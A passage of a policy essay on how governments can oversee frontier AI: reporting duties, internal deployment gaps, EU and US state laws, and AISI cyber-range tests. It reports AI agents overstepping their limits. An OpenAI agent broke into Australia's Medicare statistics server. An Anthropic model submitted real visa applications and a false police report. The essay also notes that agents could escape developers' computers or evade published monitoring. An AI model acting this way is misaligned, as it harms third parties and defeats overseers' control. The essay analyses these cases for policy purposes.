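A late result is also less valuable. If half the harm happens before the result arrives, the value of the test falls from about 6 to about 2, and if all of it does, the test is worthless. The test is also worthless if so many businesses have come to rely on the model by then that restricting it would cause a loss of 60. Even if the test flagged the model, the expected loss from leaving it alone would be smaller, at 47, so the government would not restrict it, which illustrates Collingridge's dilemma.

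### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock want governments to be able to act quickly without deciding yet what to do. Their case has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
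3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The second assumption is a reason not to write detailed rules now. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to anticipate problems with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. Bad rules are also hard to remove. But the fourth assumption is a reason to start preparing now. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to handle companies' secrets takes years whatever rules a government chooses, so it can start before it knows which rules it needs.

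They recommend that governments require developers to publish some safety information and report more sensitive details in confidence, with auditors to check both. Governments should also protect whistleblowers, test models, hire technical experts, share information with allies, and help companies guard their models against theft. In the United States, Congress should not override state AI laws until it has decided what to replace them with.

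Where rules are necessary, Winter and Bullock want them to be easy to update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6m on the final training run of the base model it was built on. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but a threshold written into law could still have missed the model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could.

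Most of these measures would cost companies little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which the government abandoned after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They would accept an "almost unlimited" cost to taxpayers, because they think a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of helping with a change this large. This goes too far. In the invented example, even perfect information is worth only 8.8, because it cannot save more than the decision could lose. Higher stakes would justify more spending, but only on things that would improve a decision, and a government could easily spend a lot on reports that nobody uses.

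The four assumptions are also not equally well supported. The first is a forecast that many experts reject. But a government that thinks the forecast has only a modest chance of being right can still accept the conclusion, because much of this capacity would also be useful against ordinary cyberattacks and faulty AI agents.

### How the ability to act can be lost

Winter and Bullock mostly treat options as something governments have to build. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments already have an important option, the ability to restrain AI development, and could lose it before deciding whether to use it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

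He starts from a possible international agreement. Countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips from all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. Rivals could check that everyone complied. He then asks what could make such an agreement unworkable.

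The most important obstacle is that a finished model is much easier to hide than a training run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a reliable way to prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips.

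Better training methods also make any limit on computing power less effective. Each year they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60, depending on the estimate. If a dangerous model needs ten times the permitted amount today, developers could train an equally capable one within the limit after about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one.

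Barnett thinks political obstacles, such as a country's refusal to accept inspections, can be reversed. He thinks the spread of chips to many small owners would be difficult to undo, and that advances in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Since nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, he advises governments to act early. He recommends that they track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few countries, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, follow AI capabilities closely, and start talks between the United States and China.

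The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because no government can recall them. AISI estimates that the best of these are only four to eight months behind the best closed models, which leaves governments little time to decide. Otherwise, the argument depends more on which kind of restraint a government wants. Barnett acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments that would accept lower assurance, for instance by relying on lawsuits or companies' safety reports. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading will fail anyway, so governments lose little by not preparing for such attempts.

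Barnett's advice to keep chips in a few large data centres also conflicts with Collingridge's view that many small units keep more options open. Collingridge had in mind the option of switching from a faulty technology to another, which is easier when there is variety. Barnett wants to be able to stop AI altogether, and concentration helps with that. A government that keeps chips concentrated so that it can halt AI later may therefore leave its economy more dependent on a few suppliers.

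Barnett writes that rules which let anyone develop a catastrophically dangerous model may fail to preserve the option of restraint later. So governments that hope to postpone the decision about restraint may at some point have to make it, by forbidding a training run, to keep that option open. Winter and Bullock agree that preparation may at some stage stop being enough, but they don't say how a government would recognise that stage.

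### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to be based on evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors took a similar position in 2024. They wrote that if policymakers choose "highly committal" policies, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Some evidence never becomes public. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing an account of the cause. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown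 nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Companies may also have reasons not to create evidence. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers in their products, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Unless the law requires developers to record such dangers, governments may end up waiting for evidence that developers are best placed to produce but would rather not write down.

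Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. They quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also criticised the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

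Their main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model or report an accident. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting requirement sooner, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

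They listed 15 process measures, including risk assessments, whistleblower protections and reports on how people use a model after release. By February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States only one each, a government institute. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety policies.

The two sides were much closer by July 2025. Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors, who now listed their company ties, warned that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure to governments and the public, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. Casper and colleagues' list includes most of these measures.

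They still differ on how to judge burdensome rules. Bommasani's group would focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. This keeps governments from blaming AI for old problems, but researchers can measure marginal risk only for models that exist, and Casper and colleagues worry most about unprecedented harm. As the invented example illustrates, the evidence needed depends on how burdensome the rule is and how bad the harm would be, so a two-week delay should require much less than a permanent ban.

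### Is learning neutral ground?

People who disagree about AI risk could still agree to gather more evidence before deciding what to do. In the invented example, testing is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance that a model is dangerous between about 2% and 38%. People below that range will see testing as a waste of time because even a flag wouldn't justify restricting the model, and so will people above it, because even a clean result wouldn't justify releasing it. The range depends on everyone trusting the test, and real evaluations are often less reliable than the one in the example.

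Sceptics fear that officials who can see inside AI companies may find reasons to intervene, and that laws which at first require only paperwork may later require licences. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously and answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies. They left broader emergency powers out of their recommendations because a government could abuse such powers. Casper and colleagues reply that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because people found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not be protected from information.

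That reply works for test results and accident reports, which don't by themselves let an official stop anything. It works less well for Barnett's chip monitoring, since he acknowledges that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. A sceptic can reasonably support collecting test results and accident reports while opposing chip monitoring.

Other people fear that studying AI will become an excuse for delay. Development continues while officials study it, so a long inquiry favours whoever wants no restrictions. California offers some evidence on both sides. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and he later signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. His request for advice led to a law that gives officials more evidence, but the process took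 a year, and the new law dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

A government can make delay less likely by setting a date for its decision and agreeing in advance which findings would lead it to act. It can also hold back a release for a few weeks while it runs a test, as long as the test is worth the wait. The developer could still use the model internally during those weeks, so a hold on release would not protect against an agent escaping from its own computers.

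## What developers know and governments do not

A government can't test a model or hold back its release unless it knows the model exists. The information gap is the difference between what developers and governments know about which models exist, what they can do, how developers use them internally, what has gone wrong with them, and what developers' staff are afraid of.

Governments can learn some of these things more easily than others. Once a model is on sale, anyone can see that it exists, and a state institute can find out much of what it can do by using it as a customer. An accident may leave traces in the victim's computers. But outsiders have no direct way to see how a company's engineers use an unreleased model, or what worries them about it.

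### Systems that regulators have never heard of

The gap is hardest to close for models that only the developer's employees use, because outsiders get none of the evidence that a public release produces. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a release leads to user complaints, press coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors, whether or not the developer cooperates.

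Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, including those a public model would refuse. Companies may let an internal model do things no developer would let a customer's chatbot do, such as rewrite experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under its rules, then demands information, checks whether the company complied and punishes it if it didn't. With an internal model, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. Whether the rules apply depends on facts such as how much computing power the company used for training, and the regulator often can't demand those facts until it knows that the rules apply.

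The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and parameters. But officials would first have to know which company to ask. The bill enforces its demands by banning the release of a model if its developer doesn't comply, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without facing the ban. Kwon and Casper expect that officials would learn of such a model only from a whistleblower or when the company released it.

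Internal models also change constantly. Customers want a stable product, so companies usually release public models in versions that a regulator can test one at a time. But employees can work with an internal model that gets new training every day. If a company assesses that model in January and then keeps training it and giving it new tools, the model may be far more capable by March, even though no single change seemed large enough to report.

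Regulators in other dangerous industries get information much earlier. American nuclear inspectors work inside power plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Drug companies must send regulators their plans for a clinical trial before it begins.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent made the server follow its instructions without a password and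 read internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The offices of the Prime Minister and several other ministers learned of the breach on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute.

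The news therefore took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office. For about eight weeks, OpenAI had no record of the breach. OpenAI then took four weeks to tell the Australian government, which took another nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. A legal deadline could have shortened the four weeks. The eight weeks depended on how closely OpenAI watched its agents, and the government was at fault for the nine days.

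OpenAI's own rules for reporting incidents, published on 16 September, put cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying public disclosure can be good for security, because other attackers could exploit a flaw before the victim fixes it, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged to him that the company's procedures were not good enough.

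Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Australian side was not keen on publicity either, and the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September.

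In this case, OpenAI's goodwill did lead to a warning. Services Australia started investigating only after reading OpenAI's email, so without the company's search and its decision to write, the breach might have stayed secret. But OpenAI decided when to write, whom to write to and what to include, and the Australian government could not check whether OpenAI had missed or left out other break-ins.

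A government review then recommended that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It also plans a new regulator that could evaluate models and impose large penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that these steps did not immediately create a duty to report. The government intends to legislate in 2027.

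### When Washington asked developers to wait

AISI's access to models before release depended on the American government as well as on developers' goodwill, as became clear in September 2026. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

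The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable for models that can break into computer networks. In June, President Trump had already signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which American agencies could get a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

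AISI had already missed one important model. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Rival developers' best models often have similar abilities, which supports his argument, but each model also has its own weaknesses. Because AISI doesn't choose which models it misses, it may miss the one that matters most.

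On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart, though the restriction may have lasted longer. Developers could then share new models with AISI again, but they were not required to.

In the Medicare case, the developer was slow to share bad news. In the British case, a developer's own government could press it not to share a model, even if it was willing to. A British law requiring access would have given AISI a firmer claim to access, but OpenAI and Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments. They might have responded by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere.

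The American government's access has been just as insecure. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report the results of safety tests before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department used emergency powers under a 1950 law, as directed by the Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked.

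### An American duty without a penalty

In October 2026 the White House demanded more information from developers after another accident. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer 2026: *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and reported them itself, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

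The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up days earlier, responded that developers must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But it did not explain how it would check that companies complied or what would happen if they didn't, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Jay Clayton, the task force's head, later said it was working on a reporting process. It has until about the start of February 2027 to send the president its recommendations, based on the 120-day deadline in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

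Congress could add penalties, but a badly worded law might miss the incidents that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would give companies 15 days to report an incident and set fines of up to $2m a day. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The break-in therefore might not have counted, even though it became public just before the bill was introduced.

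### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has the strongest legal powers to obtain information. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, who may ask for access to the source code.

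A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50bn, the maximum is $1.5bn. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so nobody yet knows how willing it will be to fine the largest developers.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives them between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. This duty applies throughout a model's life, so developers may have to report an accident even if they never release the model.

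The EU's powers are weaker over internal models. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal models that a company relies on for real work in the EU. But the code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and risks only when the developer puts the model on the market. Before then, the Commission mostly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. The developer also judges for itself whether a change to a model is important enough to require a new assessment.

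### What three American states require

California's SB 53 deals with internal deployment more directly. Since 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety.

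New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. It also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers must share the cost of running the system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. New York will therefore know which companies to question, although the register won't list their internal models.

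Both states require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A developer could argue that a model used by 50 researchers is still an experiment. Kwon and Casper suggest basing such duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. Another option is to apply them once the total computing power a model uses while running passes a threshold. That would be harder to evade, but it could cover a harmless model in heavy use and miss a dangerous one used sparingly.

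Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The table compares the EU's rules with those of California and New York as of December 2026.

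| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Which models exist | Notice within two weeks of meeting the conditions for systemic risk | No register | Register of developers, renewed every two years, without a list of internal models |
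| What they can do | Detailed report when a model goes on the market | Public report before release | Public report before release |
| How the company uses them | General description of safety procedures | Confidential summary of risks, normally every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter |
| What has gone wrong | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
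| What staff fear | Protection for reporting breaches of the Act | Protection for staff who work on the gravest risks | No section on whistleblowers |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations, as announced by the governor |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

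The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A $1m fine is 0.002% of $50bn in revenue, and bad publicity may worry a large developer more. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, but the governor's office then announced much lower limits, according to JD Supra.

The state laws could also disappear. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws in the same areas. A single federal duty could be better than several state ones, but only if it requires at least as much information.

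### Would these deadlines have helped Australia?

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August at the latest. If it discovered the breach that day, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August. Services Australia would have received its warning between two and almost four weeks earlier.

But California's law probably would not have applied. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it can also involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and OpenAI considered the exposed data to be mostly harmless statistics and file names. With a narrow definition, officials don't have to read about trivial faults, but they also miss small incidents that could warn them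 of a larger one.

Even for a reportable incident, the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign victim. A useful reporting law would therefore require the developer to notify whoever was harmed as well as its regulator.

These deadlines also begin only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. Heavy penalties for late reports could make companies reluctant to look. Australia plans to reduce this problem by giving companies that report on time some protection from penalties. A government could also require developers to keep and regularly check records of what their agents do.

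### What staff can report

Employees may be the only people who know that a company's report is false or that a risky internal project exists. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. This addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 open letter from AI company staff. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on their response.

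The protection is narrow, though. An engineer who builds data centre software and discovers a dangerous experiment may not qualify, because assessing such risks is not part of the job. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general employment law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

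Legal protection also cannot make people speak up. An employee has to recognise the danger, realise that a regulator would want to know about it, and accept that future employers may hold the report against them. Employees can be wrong, especially if they see only one part of a project. A regulator that receives a warning therefore needs staff who can understand the system and the power to inspect it. Otherwise it has to rely on what the employee and the company say.

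### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer, with access to its staff and systems. They can come across a model or a problem that no official would have known to ask about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The company could then fix them before a real attacker or an agent found them.

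Outside experts can also investigate after an accident, as METR did in August 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face's own records would show only what OpenAI's agents did to its systems, but METR could also count the other agents that had stayed out of the attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, but those promises are voluntary. A company that invites evaluators can also limit what they publish. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's study of its research, so a government reading the public report could not see all the evidence that the evaluators saw.

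A government could require evaluators to report to it directly. Anthropic's draft bill goes partway by requiring outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. But a slowly growing danger might not count as imminent. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, works for the government and can tell it what is happening without waiting for an emergency.

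### Secrets, leaks and paperwork

Developers have understandable reasons to resist disclosure. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose information about their internal models, including the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, what share of changes to training systems a human expert reviews, and how the company has tested its safeguards. Some of this information would be valuable to competitors. For example, a sudden shift of computing power to internal models could reveal a new research strategy and lead rivals to speed up their own work.

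They suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. A company could also reveal some facts after a short delay, when they matter less to competitors. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets this way. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to keep a report from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from the government.

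Security is a more serious worry. A detailed description of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker evade the monitoring, and if the description were published, a badly behaved AI model could read it and do the same. Officials could reduce the danger of leaks by reading the most sensitive records at the company's offices and taking away only their own conclusions.

The burden of reporting depends on what the government asks for. Some tests of how well a model can do research require a lot of computing power and careful preparation. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the results after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They expect the extra work to be modest, because developers already run such tests before releasing a model. Companies that operate in several places also face different deadlines and forms for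 the same incident. According to Davis Polk, New York can reduce this duplication by accepting a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own.

A duty to send a report doesn't make a company wait for approval. Industry groups objected to the American reporting requirement of 2024, saying that a government review would slow innovation, but that objection applies to rules that do make companies wait. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would do so by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible extension of another 30.

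The hardest problem is selective disclosure, because a company can mislead the government without lying. Suppose a developer reports that human experts review 95% of all changes to its training code. The figure could be accurate even if the remaining 5% included every change an AI agent had made to the software that monitors that agent. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but it receives summaries and has no independent way to check them. To catch the omission, an inspector would need the right to see the list of changes and enough skill to notice what the review left out.

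## What safety tests can and cannot show

An inspector who finds a risky model inside a company still has to work out what it can do, usually by testing it. Testing works well for narrow questions, such as whether a model can take over one simulated network, but ministers usually have broader questions, such as whether the country's hospitals are in danger.

### How an evaluation works

Testers start by choosing a threat. AISI, for example, studies the threat of an AI agent breaking into an organisation's network with little or no human help, because criminals could use such an agent to attack many more targets than they could by hand.

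They then turn the threat into tasks. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so AISI builds its own targets. Some are narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. Others are cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks where a model has to complete a long series of steps in the right order.

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a computer through software called a scaffold, which runs the model's commands and shows it the results. They also limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may use. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per narrow task when it tracks progress over time, and up to 100 million in its ranges.

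The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. For its December 2025 trends report, AISI generally ran every task ten times per model. To compare models with people, AISI sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, up to experts with at least ten years in the field, and estimates how long an expert would take. It timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

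The last step is to report how uncertain the result is. AISI calculates a model's success rate on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08. A measured success rate of 70% would then be compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 86%.

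Small differences between models' scores therefore often mean nothing. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. In April, AISI had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, which differs more from that model's later score than GPT-5.5's score does.

### AISI's cyber results

In late 2023, the models that AISI tested completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone early in a security career. By December 2025, the best models completed 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. The length of the tasks that models could finish in half of their attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

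That estimate soon looked too slow. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded that trend.

The ranges are harder than the narrow tasks. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a small corporate network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of the model finished both.

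Neither range had defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a tougher range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

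AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

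The last column of the table gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

| Range | Reported | Model | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
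| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The improvement on The Last Ones between April and May could be luck, because the two intervals overlap so much. The results on Zero Energy could not be luck, because even at the bottom of the interval, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network about three times in four. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

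### What Zero Energy left out

AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off. The simulated network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off some standard Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which Help Net Security notes is unusual for a company today.

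The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cybersecurity, had helped AISI review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. He said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, given the poor security the NCSC often sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

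Haigh's reading seems right. Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some ways and harder in others, and the balance differs between organisations. It had no defenders, which is some comfort to a bank with a security team on duty all night but not to a small clinic without one.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a "hardened", or well-protected, target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, yet the model beat it every time. The term matters because OpenAI's safety policy uses it to define the highest level of cyber risk, "Critical". A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could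 not rule out that Astra had reached the level, and by September it was treating the model as Critical.

### From ability to harm

The expected harm from cyberattacks is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance each succeeds, times the damage a successful attack does. A test like Zero Energy mostly helps estimate the chance of success, and only for networks that resemble the simulation.

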